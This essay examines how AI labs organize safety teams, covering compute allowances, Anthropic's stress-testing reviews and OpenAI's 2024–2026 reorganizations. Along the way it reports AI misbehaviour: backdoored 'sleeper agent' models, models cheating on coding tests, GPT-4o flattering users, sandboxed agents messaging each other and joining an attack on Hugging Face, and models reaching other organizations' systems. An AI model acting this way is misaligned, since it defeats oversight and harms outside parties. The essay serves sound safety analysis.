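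Outside experts estimated that OpenAI used $4 million to $15 million of compute to investigate the Hugging Face incident, according to Fortune (2026). This shows that a lab will pay for safety work in an emergency, but not how much it regularly spends on safety research.

Restricting a dangerous model does not automatically free compute for safety work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the company restricted Astra on August 7, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the drop, because researchers found other uses for the chips. A safety team that persuades its lab to pause one model may therefore see the compute go to another, and has to ask separately for any chips it wants for its own tests.

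### AI agents as a safety resource

Safety researchers also need to use AI models as assistants. OpenAI's researchers now give much of their coding and experimental work to agents, so a team with a small allowance for using agents will run fewer experiments than other teams.

OpenAI reported that its median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August 2026, at the prices customers pay, and that one in ten used more than $7,000. By October the median was $2,400, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarizes the company's November follow-up. That is about two doublings in two months, in line with the monthly doubling Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers reached $23,000 a day.

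A safety team of 25 people, about the size of Superalignment when it ended, would need $13.2 million of AI a year at list prices if each member used $2,400 a day, as the median researcher did in October, for 220 working days. If its managers had fixed the allowance in August at $600 a day, the team would have $3.3 million. Its headcount and place on the organization chart would be the same, but its members would have a quarter as much AI help as the median researcher in October.

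Some OpenAI staff appear to value help from AI agents more than help from colleagues. The Rundown AI reported that in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. The question was hypothetical, and people might answer differently if they had to lose actual colleagues. Researchers also complained about agents' poor judgment and "AI slop", so more agent time does not mean proportionally more good research.

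The published figures don't separate safety staff from everyone else. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organization as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure. A useful disclosure would give separate medians for safety staff and for the people training models, along with any limits on either group.

### A place in the meetings

A research lead usually decides who attends the meetings about what data to use, which tasks to reward and how long to train. The organizer can leave safety staff out without a formal decision, either by not inviting them or by settling the question in a chat beforehand. The safety staff then learn about a new reward only from the finished model.

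Agents do little to fill this gap. Even a specialist with an enormous AI budget still needs someone to tell them what the training team is about to do. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its coding agents wrote, and said that people still set research priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

A rule can guarantee safety staff a part in some decisions. When OpenAI's new monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they conclusively establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. This default helps the safety team a lot, because the team doesn't have to win an argument to stop the activity when the evidence is unclear.

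But the rule applies only when a run is already under way and something looks badly wrong, so nobody is paged when a research lead chooses next month's training rewards.

### Trust earned by useful work

Executives can order a training team to invite a safety specialist, but they can't make the engineers take the specialist seriously. Engineers can agree to a suggestion but give it the lowest priority. The specialist may then have no way to get a working method into the training code.

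Rohin Shah heads Google DeepMind's work on AGI safety and alignment. In an interview with Robert Wiblin recorded in December 2025, he argued that implementing safety work within a company that has many competing constraints is harder than figuring out what work to do. He wants safety researchers to do practical work that companies will use, and to spend less effort pursuing commitments from them. The history of the 20% pledge gives his advice some support.

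Nanda's team has moved in a similar direction. It used to hope to reverse-engineer models completely, but Nanda explained that it now favors problems tied to a concrete safety goal, on which researchers can measure progress using today's models. This should also make it easier to get requests approved, though Nanda argued for the change as a way to do better research. An engineer can test a specialist's claim that a change halves the rate at which a model hides failed steps, but has to take the specialist's word that they understand part of the model.

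Both accounts come from heads of safety teams at one company, and neither includes a count of the requests that were granted because of the strategy. The strategy works less well for researchers who study problems that current models don't have yet, because they can't show an engineer an immediate improvement. Much of Superalignment's work was of this kind. Kahn reported that after Leike left, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theoretical ways to make future ones safe. A safety team that chooses projects to please the people who control its access will tend to neglect the long-term questions that those people neglect.

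Agents may also be removing some of the everyday contact that builds trust. OpenAI reports that several of its teams held office hours to help researchers fix their experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 and one team stopped holding them. Researchers now ask an agent instead. This saves time, but safety specialists who used to learn about new training runs when researchers asked for help will hear about fewer of them.

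### Structure or leaders' priorities

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) noted that supporters of dedicated safety teams say such a team is the best way to secure resources and a say in decisions. OpenAI's Superalignment team fits this claim poorly, because it was short of compute despite having a name, its own leaders, a clear mission and, at first, a co-leader on the company's board.

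The safety team never controlled its own budget. Executives outside the team decided each quarter how many chips it got, so it lacked an important part of independence. To give it that independence, those same executives would have had to give up control of the chips.

The timing suggests that people and priorities affected access to compute more than organizational structure did. Superalignment was still a separate team after November 2023, but most of Kahn's sources said its access got worse once Sutskever was gone. If the dissenting source is right that access was poor from the start, then even a chief scientist with a board seat could not get enough compute from colleagues who had other plans for it.

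OpenAI's actions in August 2026, a month after it merged safety into research, fit the same explanation. It paid for much more monitoring and gave safety work first priority for secure systems, probably because of the Hugging Face incident and the early results from Astra rather than the merger.

Structure can still affect how long such a priority lasts. Superalignment had to ask for compute every quarter, and an executive could refuse in a private message. OpenAI's leaders would have to change a published requirement covering three teams to withdraw resources from the monitoring, and people in all three would notice.

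## Standalone safety teams and how they become isolated

Labs have good reasons to keep setting up separate safety teams, even though a team that has to ask for chips every quarter is not very independent. Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team illustrates most of these reasons. Evan Hubinger announced it in January 2024, with Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid as its first members. Its mandate was to attack Anthropic's own alignment techniques and evaluations and show how they could fail.

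### What separation protects

A separate team can pursue questions that take longer than a product cycle. In *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, Hubinger (2024) describes his team's research on "model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them, much as biologists study a disease in mice to learn about it in people. The team's "sleeper agents" put security holes into code when their input suggested that the year was 2024. The researchers then gave these models the usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless, but the hidden behavior survived. A product team would struggle to justify this work because it has no need for a model with a concealed defect.

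The team is also free to report bad results. Since October 2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, has required internal feedback on every report about a model's dangerous capabilities or about safeguards. Hubinger's team handles that review and acts as what he calls a "second line of defense". Other staff run the evaluations and build the safeguards, and his team looks for flaws in their work. A reviewer from another team has less reason to want a safeguard to be good enough than someone who has spent months working on it.

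When the specialists work together, their research improves their reviews. People who have trained a model to deceive its trainers know which reassuring test results such a model could also produce. Hubinger wants to use the misaligned models as test cases. An argument for a new model's safety is bad if it would also have led reviewers to call a sleeper agent safe. If nobody finds a convincing way to argue that very advanced systems are safe, the same models can be evidence for a pause.

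Finally, people know whom to hold responsible. Hubinger told his audience that anyone with concerns about Anthropic's safety practices should come to him. He asked readers of *evhub's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, what Anthropic should do differently, because finding the company's safety mistakes is one of the team's core responsibilities. He promised to read every answer but warned that he would probably not reply, to avoid revealing anything private.

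### The team's part in the risk reports

The Stress-Testing team's first big public review was of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report assessed whether Claude Opus 4 might take harmful actions of its own that contributed to a later catastrophe, and concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team had access to all the information that Bowman and colleagues had, checked the facts and reanalyzed many of the results. Its written review accepted the overall conclusion but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Anthropic published the review, although Bowman and colleagues disagreed with parts of it and had not settled every dispute.

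Bowman and colleagues wrote that the drafting and reviews led them to substantially revise their account of the threats. The work also influenced training by supporting changes meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful and easier to monitor. But the outside evaluator METR reviewed the report too, so it is hard to tell how much of the influence was METR's. The stakes were also fairly low. Anthropic (2025) described the reviews as a pilot for a possible future accountability process, and its policy did not yet depend on the report because Opus 4 had not reached the relevant capability threshold.

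The Stress-Testing team kept this role in 2026. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz described the procedure for that model: a team called Takeoff Intel tested for specific capabilities, Stress-Testing criticized the results, the Responsible Scaling Officer received them, and the chief executive decided. For the Mythos Preview model, Anthropic gave Stress-Testing the passages it had removed from the public version of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) and asked for the team's opinion on the cuts. This check is useful because a company can easily mistake embarrassing information for a trade secret.

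Internal reviewers who read a finished report may still miss mistakes in how the work behind it was done. In the same update, Anthropic disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes, and acknowledged that this standard of rigor would be insufficient for more capable models.

Outside reviewers do not depend on the company for promotions, but they see only what it lets them see. In *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR bluntly concluded that this part of Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing.

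Anthropic also tried an AI reviewer in August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company gave a copy of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code and asked it whether the draft misrepresented or omitted anything. After 24 minutes the model produced a review that acknowledged its conflict of interest and made three criticisms, which Anthropic published. The model had excellent access to internal material, but it was not an independent reviewer because Anthropic had trained it.

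### How isolation happens

A rule brings the Stress-Testing team into contact with each important new model, an advantage that a lab could easily fail to give a standalone team. Without such a rule, a team can lose touch with the models its lab is building even if nobody wants it to.

Suppose a safety team wants to detect deception in models that carry out plans over several weeks. The lab has no such model yet, so the researchers train a small one of their own. This is sensible, because the lab set up the team to think ahead. After a year they have a detector that reads the small model's activations and catches most of its lies, with false alarms on only 1% of honest answers.

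The lab's main model is far larger and has a different design. It gives ten million answers a day, so a 1% false alarm rate would mean about 100,000 false alarms a day. Someone has to rebuild the detector for this model, reduce the false alarms and make it fast enough that customers don't notice a delay, which might take four engineers six months.

The safety and post-training teams both like the deception detector, but neither has the engineers to adapt it for production, and each expects the other to do it. The safety researchers consider the method finished, want to move on to the next question, and can't edit the production code anyway. The head of post-training has a launch in eight weeks and no targets related to deception.

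The isolation can then get worse without any new decision. The training engineers stop attending the safety team's talks because the last few weren't useful to them. The safety researchers hear less about current models, so they pick their next problem from papers and from each other, and that problem is likely to be even less relevant to what the lab needs.

Eventually an executive reviewing budgets asks what the team changed that year, and the team can point only to a paper and a detector that nobody runs. The executive cuts the team or spreads its members among other teams to bring them closer to the work. The lab could probably have avoided this by assigning an engineer at the start to adapt the team's successful research for use.

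### What happens to old research teams

The best numbers on fading contact come from a study of ordinary industrial research, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982). Katz and Allen tested whether a stable group comes to believe that it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field and that outsiders have nothing to offer.

Katz and Allen studied 345 professionals in 50 project groups at one American company's research facility. On a random day each week for 15 weeks, everyone listed the people they had talked to about work. Seven department managers and two laboratory directors used a seven-point scale to rate the projects they knew. Katz and Allen then sorted the groups into bands of ten by their members' average time on the project.

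| Average time on the project | Average performance rating |
|---|---|
| Under 1.5 years | 4.29 |
| 1.5 to 2.4 years | 4.89 |
| 2.5 to 3.4 years | 4.87 |
| 3.5 to 4.9 years | 4.82 |
| 5 years or more | 4.07 |

None of the ten longest-standing groups was among the facility's better performers. The members' ages didn't explain this, because the link between age and performance disappeared once Katz and Allen controlled for time on the project.

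Among the 30 groups with an average tenure of at least 2.5 years, longer-standing groups talked less with professionals outside the company (a correlation of −0.32). They also talked less among themselves, though Katz and Allen had expected old teams to become closer. Perhaps each member had settled into a narrow specialty and had less to discuss with the others.

The contacts that mattered depended on the kind of work. In the 12 product development groups, time on the project had a correlation of −0.39 with performance. The correlation shrank to −0.20 once the researchers allowed for how much a group talked to other parts of the company, such as marketing and manufacturing. Allowing for contact with outside professionals did not shrink it in the same way. The older development groups seem to have suffered mainly from losing touch with the people who would make and sell their products. For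 a safety team, the closest equivalent to those people would be the teams that train and release models.

That comparison needs care because only six of the 30 older groups did research, the work most like a standalone safety team's, and six were too few to test whether communication explained their decline. The study also compared different groups instead of following the same ones over time, so managers may have left weaker groups unchanged for longer. These were project teams, which Katz and Allen expected to decline faster than specialist departments, so the findings also support Allen's case against leaving specialists on one project for years.

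Katz and Allen found that groups performed best when they mixed newcomers with veterans, though not when lengths of service varied too widely. A lab could copy this by rotating a few people at a time between its safety and model teams.

### Two teams that OpenAI ended

If a safety team ended because it was isolated, there should be signs well beforehand that its results were going unused and its contact with colleagues was fading. If it ended because the company's priorities changed, the end should follow a new strategy, a new source of money or the loss of a powerful supporter, and it could come even while colleagues were still using the team's work. OpenAI's Superalignment team ran short of compute and lost its strongest backer. Neither of the company's best-documented cases since then fits the isolation account well.

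OpenAI broke up its AGI Readiness team in October 2024, when Miles Brundage, the team's senior adviser, resigned after more than six years at the company. The team studied whether OpenAI and the world were prepared to develop and govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Brundage said that neither OpenAI, nor any other leading lab, nor the world was ready, and that he didn't think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial.

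Brundage's team at OpenAI mostly produced advice, so it had no techniques for engineers to adapt. He still had access to the people in charge, since he wrote that he had already told executives and the board a good deal about what OpenAI needed to do. They may have ignored him, but that would be a different problem from isolation. He said he left because he wanted more independence and because the limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive. A separate team is supposed to protect that kind of freedom, but working in one had not given him enough of it.

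OpenAI's priorities were also shifting. News reports said the company had to restructure as a for-profit business to keep the $6.6 billion it had just raised, and many safety staff had already left. Brundage told colleagues that the economic research group would move under the new chief economist, other teams would take the remaining staff, and a new Mission Alignment team would take over some projects. He didn't blame the restructuring, and he said OpenAI had offered to support his independent work. His departure and the change in priorities still explain the timing better than isolation does.

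OpenAI's Mission Alignment team did not last long either. The company created it in September 2024 to promote its stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had moved the team's seven employees to other teams and made the team's leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist".

Promoting a mission does not normally produce results that a model team could adapt, so there is again little sign that one failed to do so. Executives may have decided that the team made no difference, which would match the last step of isolation. But OpenAI moved all seven people, which suggests that it still wanted them and no longer wanted a separate group for this purpose. On balance, this looks more like a change of priorities than isolation, though the evidence is limited.

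Age does not easily explain why these teams ended. Mission Alignment lasted less than a year and a half and Superalignment only ten months, and groups that young in Katz and Allen's study were still improving. Teams may decline sooner in AI because the field moves faster, but this is a guess.

The two explanations can work together. New priorities may determine when a company cuts a team, while isolation determines how many colleagues object. If a training team relied on the safety group's detector every day, that team's managers would have a selfish reason to defend the people who maintained it. The known cases are also a skewed sample, because journalists write about teams with famous leaders or grand names. A small team that gradually dissolved because nobody used its work would attract much less attention.

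### Research that no product needs yet

Product teams already have a reason to fix problems that affect the current model, so a standalone safety team adds most when it works on problems they have no reason to work on. Some of its results should therefore look useless for a while, and an executive who cuts the team for producing nothing useful may be using the wrong test.

Anthropic's deliberately misaligned models support this argument. They had no use in any product, but the company later relied on this line of research when it assessed Mythos Preview. The April 2026 update on that model reported that small changes to Anthropic's normal training had not readily produced models with coherent or subtle misalignment, which was some evidence that the company had not created such a model by accident. The evidence was weaker because the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4 models, which were much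 less capable than Mythos Preview. Even long-term research has to keep up with current models if a lab is going to rely on it.

Any team can defend unused research by saying it is ahead of its time, including a team that has wasted five years. The defense is more convincing when the researchers can say in advance what would make their work necessary. For example, a team studying deception that lasts several weeks could say its work will be needed once the lab's models start to work unsupervised for that long. If that happens and still nobody uses the research, the team can no longer say it is ahead of its time.

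### DeepMind's interpretability team changes direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team used to pursue one such long-term goal, complete reverse-engineering. In December 2025, Nanda announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned away from it over the previous year, mainly because it no longer looked achievable. He told Wiblin that the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead, because he saw no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

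The team calls its tests on current models proxy tasks because they stand in for a later safety goal. For example, a team that hopes to catch deceptive models one day might first try to uncover a secret that researchers have trained into a current model. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the researchers try the simplest methods first, such as asking the model directly or reading its written reasoning, and develop more complicated ones only if those fail. Projects that start from curiosity are still allowed, but the post recommends giving them a time limit and ending with a proxy task, because such work can lead down "rabbit holes".

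These rules address isolation where it starts, in the team's choice of problems. A method that has already beaten simple alternatives on a current model needs less adaptation, and the team got this benefit without joining a product group.

Critics object that the new approach will filter out the most important discoveries. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that it is nearly impossible to predict how a great breakthrough will matter. The commenter's examples were Newton and Darwin, who could hardly have explained how their theories would change the world before developing them, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to produce results within ten years. These examples are a little unfair because they leave out researchers who followed their curiosity and found nothing. But Nanda's team can't know in advance which of its abandoned projects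 would have led to an important discovery.

*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects more specifically to how the new approach judges methods. Studying a model's internals takes many resources, and this approach compares it with less demanding methods that look only at inputs and outputs. Researchers will therefore keep whichever method performs better, even if it teaches them little about how the model works. The essay's example is a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. Nobody can trace which part of an activation led to a given explanation, so the tool adds little understanding. Its explanations can also describe thoughts the model never had, which makes it a poor monitor.

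The complaint has some force, because simple methods may work well on current models but fail on later ones that are better at hiding what they are doing. A proxy task on today's models can't rule that out. But a team that refuses such tests has no good way to learn that it is on the wrong track, and Nanda's team had already spent years on the ambitious version.

If dangerous systems are two or three years away, a complete theory of neural networks that takes ten years will arrive too late, and partial tools are more useful. If they are twenty years away, giving up on the theory now could be a serious mistake. Nanda recommends the pragmatic approach only "on the margin", meaning that more researchers should adopt it than do today. Some should presumably keep working on the complete theory, and they will need an employer willing to wait for the results.

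## Safety staff inside model and product teams

Embedded safety staff work alongside the people training a lab's current model. This work happens during training, even if a theory of neural networks is still ten years away.

### A training cycle from the inside

Little of this work is documented publicly, so the example here is invented. Suppose a safety researcher joins a post-training team that is about to train a model to fix software bugs. The team has collected 50,000 practice tasks, and the model earns a reward of 1 if its code passes a task's tests and 0 if it fails.

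The researcher first runs the official solution to every task and finds that 2,000 solutions fail because the tests are broken. A correct fix cannot pass those tests, so the model can earn a reward only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognizes the test and prints the expected answer. Deleting the 2,000 tasks takes an afternoon. An outside adviser could have told the team to use clean data, and the team would have agreed, but the adviser would not have been working with the task files and so could have missed the broken tests.

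The reward comes next. Suppose honest attempts pass 60% of the time and cheating passes 95% of the time. Reinforcement learning will then favor cheating, which earns 0.95 per attempt on average, while honest work earns 0.60. The researcher proposes a monitor that reads each attempt and gives −1 whenever it catches a cheat. If the monitor catches a share *d* of the cheats, cheating earns on average

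0.95 × (1 − d) − d = 0.95 − 1.95d.

Cheating has no advantage over an honest attempt once *d*, the share of cheats the monitor catches, is above about 0.18. On harder tasks, where honest attempts pass only 30% of the time, the monitor has to catch a third of the cheats. Anyone who knows the current pass rates can calculate this quickly. But pass rates change as the model improves, and a central safety team might see them only in a summary after the run.

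Embedded researchers also audit rewards that other people have designed. *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems*, a forum post sharply critical of the company, traces the flattery of its GPT-4o model to training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on OpenAI's website. The flattery was so bad that OpenAI had to withdraw an update. Before a training run like this starts, a researcher on the team can ask what people are likely to press each button for, which is more specific than an adviser's warning that approval is an imperfect measure of quality.

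During the run, the researcher reads samples of the model's attempts at tasks. Suppose one attempt in 500 contains a new cheat that the monitor misses. Reading 100 attempts at random gives only an 18% chance of seeing it. But the researcher knows that the pass rate on one group of tasks jumped overnight, so they read attempts from that group. The cheat appears there in one attempt in 20, so reading 100 of them gives a chance of over 99%. An outsider who had the same logs but didn't know how the run normally behaves would probably have read at random.

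A team can be close enough to see a problem and still not understand it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, describes an example from the months before the attack on Hugging Face. As early as May 2026, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents working on unrelated tasks in separate sandboxes (closed test environments) were writing to each other on an improvised message board. The team did not understand what this meant. It saw this first sign about two months before OpenAI disclosed the attack, but it had no one who would insist on finding out why isolated agents were communicating.

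Finally, the researcher proposes changes to the next run before its design is fixed. Team leads might settle the tasks, rewards and length of a run over two weeks. Engineers then build on those choices, so any later change means redoing work. During those two weeks, the researcher can train a small model with and without the monitor and show that cheating falls from 6% of attempts to 1%, while the honest pass rate barely changes. An outside team would first have to ask for the code, the chips and an engineer's time, and could easily finish the test after the decision had been made.

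A drawback of embedding is that the researcher spends most of the year on defects in one product and may gradually adopt the team's view of which defects are serious.

### Earlier moves at Meta, Google and OpenAI

In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Most of its members moved to the group building generative AI products, and others moved to the group running AI infrastructure. Meta said they would keep supporting responsible AI work across the company.

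Meta reorganized again in 2025 and moved its AI work into a new division called Meta Superintelligence Labs. By 2026, the product group that had taken in most of the team no longer existed in its old form. Embedded safety staff at any company face this risk, because they are reorganized along with their product teams. Outsiders then can't easily tell whether those people still do safety work.

In an April 2024 memo, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to where the company builds its models. He moved other responsibility teams to a central Trust and Safety group. Google DeepMind kept its own safety researchers, and Rohin Shah was still leading a separate AGI safety and alignment team there at the end of 2025.

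OpenAI's breakup of its Superalignment team in May 2024 was partly a move toward embedding, since the company reassigned the researchers to other research groups. The Information reported soon afterwards that several AI safety experts thought having a separate team might have been a problem from the start, in part because it could create an "us-versus-them dynamic". It also said critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would give safety enough priority, since it seemed to put more power directly under Sam Altman. These views are compatible, since how well colleagues get along doesn't determine who makes the decisions.

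The clearest case of embedding at OpenAI came a year later. TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality* (2025) describes an August memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, moved the Model Behavior team into the larger Post Training team because he wanted its work closer to core model development. The team's researchers, about 14 people who shaped how the company's models interact with users, began reporting to Max Schwarzer, who led Post Training. Joanne Jang, the founding leader of Model Behavior, left it to start a group that would invent new interfaces for working with AI.

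This move made sense under the theory of specialists in firms, because a model gets its manner of speaking mostly in post-training, through rewards that the behavior researchers and training engineers have to keep adjusting together. But the researchers lost their leader in the same month. If they now think a popular model flatters its users too much, they have to persuade Schwarzer, who is also responsible for improving the model in every other way.

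### The July 2026 merger

OpenAI still had several separate safety groups at the start of 2025. In an update for the Paris AI summit that February, OpenAI (2025) listed a Preparedness team for catastrophic risks, research teams for safety and alignment, and platform safety teams that monitored products in use and passed what they learned to the other groups.

In July 2026 Chen put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff the same week that he was leaving. Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis and reports to Glaese. Chen gave the faster pace of training and releases as one reason for the change. Another was that safety work needed "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI's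 Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company*).

If a separate safety team takes two weeks to answer a question from the training team, the wait takes up about 8% of a six-month release cycle and a third of a six-week one. On the six-week cycle, the engineers will often go ahead without the answer.

Chen's problem was real, but a lab could also solve it by hiring more reviewers or by releasing models less often, since its own executives set the pace. Gizmodo offered a generous reading of OpenAI's reasoning, that a young industry is still working out where safety checks belong. It also noted that there was no direct evidence for the harsher reading, that OpenAI was cutting safety procedures to ship products faster.

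The merger also differed in kind from the Model Behavior move. Chen changed who manages the safety teams at the top, but the published parts of the memo do not assign individual researchers to specific training teams or to those teams' planning meetings.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI created the Preparedness team and the Safety Advisory Group in December 2023 under its first framework for catastrophic risks, according to AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. Two years later, the company advertised for someone to lead the preparedness work. According to SiliconANGLE (2025), the new head would develop threat models (accounts of how a model could cause harm), run tests of dangerous capabilities, and set risk thresholds, working across the research, policy and product teams. Dylan Scandinaro came from Anthropic to take the job in February 2026.

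The August dispute was about whether the team still existed after the end of July. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it then and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the aim as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*.

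In its denial to TNW, OpenAI said that cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement each have their own research leaders under Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Neither side disputes that different people now lead the different risk areas.

The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether the preparedness staff still count as a team. OpenAI's spokesperson identified Jain, who is responsible for all of safety, and mentioned a leader for each risk, but did not name anyone in charge of preparedness as a whole. After about five months, Scandinaro had moved to the narrower subject of self-improving AI. The public facts tend to support the Financial Times if a team needs its own head and agenda, and OpenAI if it only needs people who continue the same work under one executive.

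Whom the safety staff report to matters more than whether they are called embedded. TNW's original article placed the decisions with senior people "inside the teams shipping the product". If those people answer to product managers, they are fully embedded, and everyone who evaluates them will be under pressure to meet a launch date. If they answer to Jain, as OpenAI says, the arrangement is closer to hub and spoke. The only public evidence that they answer to Jain is the spokesperson's statement. It is specific enough that employees could contradict it if it were false, but it leaves out who sets the leaders' pay and who can overrule them.

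### When nobody holds the whole picture

Dividing the work by subject brings each expert closer to the relevant engineers, but some problems span several subjects. Suppose the cybersecurity lead discovers that a new model hides some of its ability when it recognizes a test. That finding also casts doubt on the biology lead's results, because both rely on similar tests. If the two leads were on one team, the biology lead would probably hear about it at their next meeting, but on separate teams, the biology lead finds out only if the cybersecurity lead thinks to mention it.

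Standards can also drift, so that after a year on separate teams, one lead may require much stronger evidence than another before calling a risk "High", even though both are applying the same term from the *Preparedness Framework*. A model that falls just short of the threshold in two areas may also be more dangerous than either result suggests, for example if it can plan an attack with a pathogen and break into a laboratory's computers. Someone has to be responsible for assessing the two results together.

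At OpenAI that responsibility presumably falls to Jain and the Safety Advisory Group. A committee can compare finished reports well enough, but it is less likely to hear about something odd that nobody has written up. Sandhini Agarwal, who was running the group in 2025, left the company in July 2026.

The events before the Hugging Face attack show how warnings can stay separate. Not For Private Gain assembled the sequence from OpenAI's own disclosures.

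| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| From May 12 | Agents that should have been isolated exchanged messages | A team noticed but missed the significance |
| June 27 | Staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation | They advised that stopping the evaluation was not required |
| July 4 | The agents crashed an internal server | The company patched it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on July 7 |
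| Later in July | About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face | The company realized a week later, after Hugging Face had announced the attack |

Someone who saw the first three signs together would have had a much better reason to stop the evaluation than anyone who saw only one. This is a good argument for making a person or team responsible for collecting such signs.

These events are a poor argument for keeping OpenAI's Preparedness team as it was, because the team still existed during all of them. The public record does not show whether it never received the warnings or received them and did not act. A named team with a broad mandate can also fail to see the whole problem. The failure was partly technical as well, because the monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these evaluations.

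Incidents like this one are not confined to one way of organizing safety work. Not For Private Gain reports that models from Anthropic and Meta also gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems after the companies accidentally left them in environments without a sandbox. Anthropic has a standalone team that looks for flaws in its safety work, while Meta had dispersed its Responsible AI team years earlier.

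### Independence and the company's answer

*The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, a blog post on the July merger, explains that the safety teams report to Glaese, and Glaese reports to Chen, who runs research. According to the post, this structure matters more than the number of safety leaders who have left.

All of a company's reporting lines eventually meet, at the chief executive if not lower, but companies differ in how soon they meet. Suppose Jain wants to stop a training run and a research lead wants to continue. Glaese is responsible for both sides and can settle the matter alone. If safety had its own vice president, the dispute would have to go to someone more senior, and more people would know about it. But Glaese came to the job as head of alignment and can probably judge a technical objection better than a chief executive could. Critics therefore have a stronger case against the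 position itself than against Glaese's holding it now.

Staff also need to believe that they can object safely. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers over what it called a breach of trust. The researchers said the dismissals would make safety workers afraid to raise concerns, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*. Employers can also dismiss people from standalone teams, so the case is not evidence against embedding in particular. But an embedded researcher who becomes more cautious after such news has fewer safety colleagues nearby to ask for support.

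OpenAI's main answer to its critics, given by Chen, is that safety staff will take part in decisions earlier. Glaese also told reporters that the company has "requirements and expectations for safe development" that vary with the level of risk, eWeek reported. Such requirements help embedded staff, who can cite them in a dispute instead of arguing the case from scratch.

The company also has a check outside the management chain, the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in the Musk v. Altman trial that the committee had formally requested a delay twice. He said that its requests for more information had delayed models many other times, and that nobody had resisted. His account is some of the best public evidence that people outside the product teams can change a launch date.

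The committee does less to protect the independence of staff lower in the company. Not For Private Gain notes that the committee consists of part-time board members and found no public sign that it has its own staff. It must therefore rely on what the company reports. If a manager persuades an embedded researcher to soften a warning, the committee will probably never learn of the stronger version.

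OpenAI's protocols for the outside assessors it brought onto its premises in November 2026 address some of these problems. They include procedures for resolving disputes, conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. A lab could adapt these rules for its own embedded staff. For example, it could give them a fixed process for handling disagreements, and stop a researcher who has just spent a year designing a model's rewards from reviewing that model's launch.

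### Which claims hold up

Good evidence supports the basic facts of the reorganizations. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed the Model Behavior move, Chen spoke openly about the merger, and both sides in the Preparedness dispute agree that different people lead the different risk areas.

OpenAI seems to have kept assessing catastrophic risks, contrary to the stronger claim that it gave this up. The three areas the spokesperson listed match those in the *Preparedness Framework*. On September 1, about a month after the reported breakup, the company gave Astra its first "Critical" rating. This shows that the assessment process could still produce an unwelcome result in cybersecurity, where the evidence was by then hard to miss. It is weaker evidence that anyone would notice a less obvious danger that crossed two areas.

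Companies also break up teams whose subjects they still care about. In November 2026 OpenAI moved its robotics researchers onto other teams, just as its general-purpose models were starting to run robots. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team* (Shao, 2026) attributes the move to new thinking about the best way to build general-purpose robots. Moving researchers to other teams is therefore weak evidence that a company has lost interest in their subject. The comparison with safety teams is limited, because robotics researchers, unlike safety staff, do not normally need independence from the people who want the product to work.

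The departures are just as ambiguous. Heidecke, Agarwal, the chief futurist Joshua Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left within a few weeks of each other. They may have objected to the new structure, but several business executives left at about the same time. Axios's *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* cites a source who said people saw the wider departures as an overdue removal of underperforming leaders.

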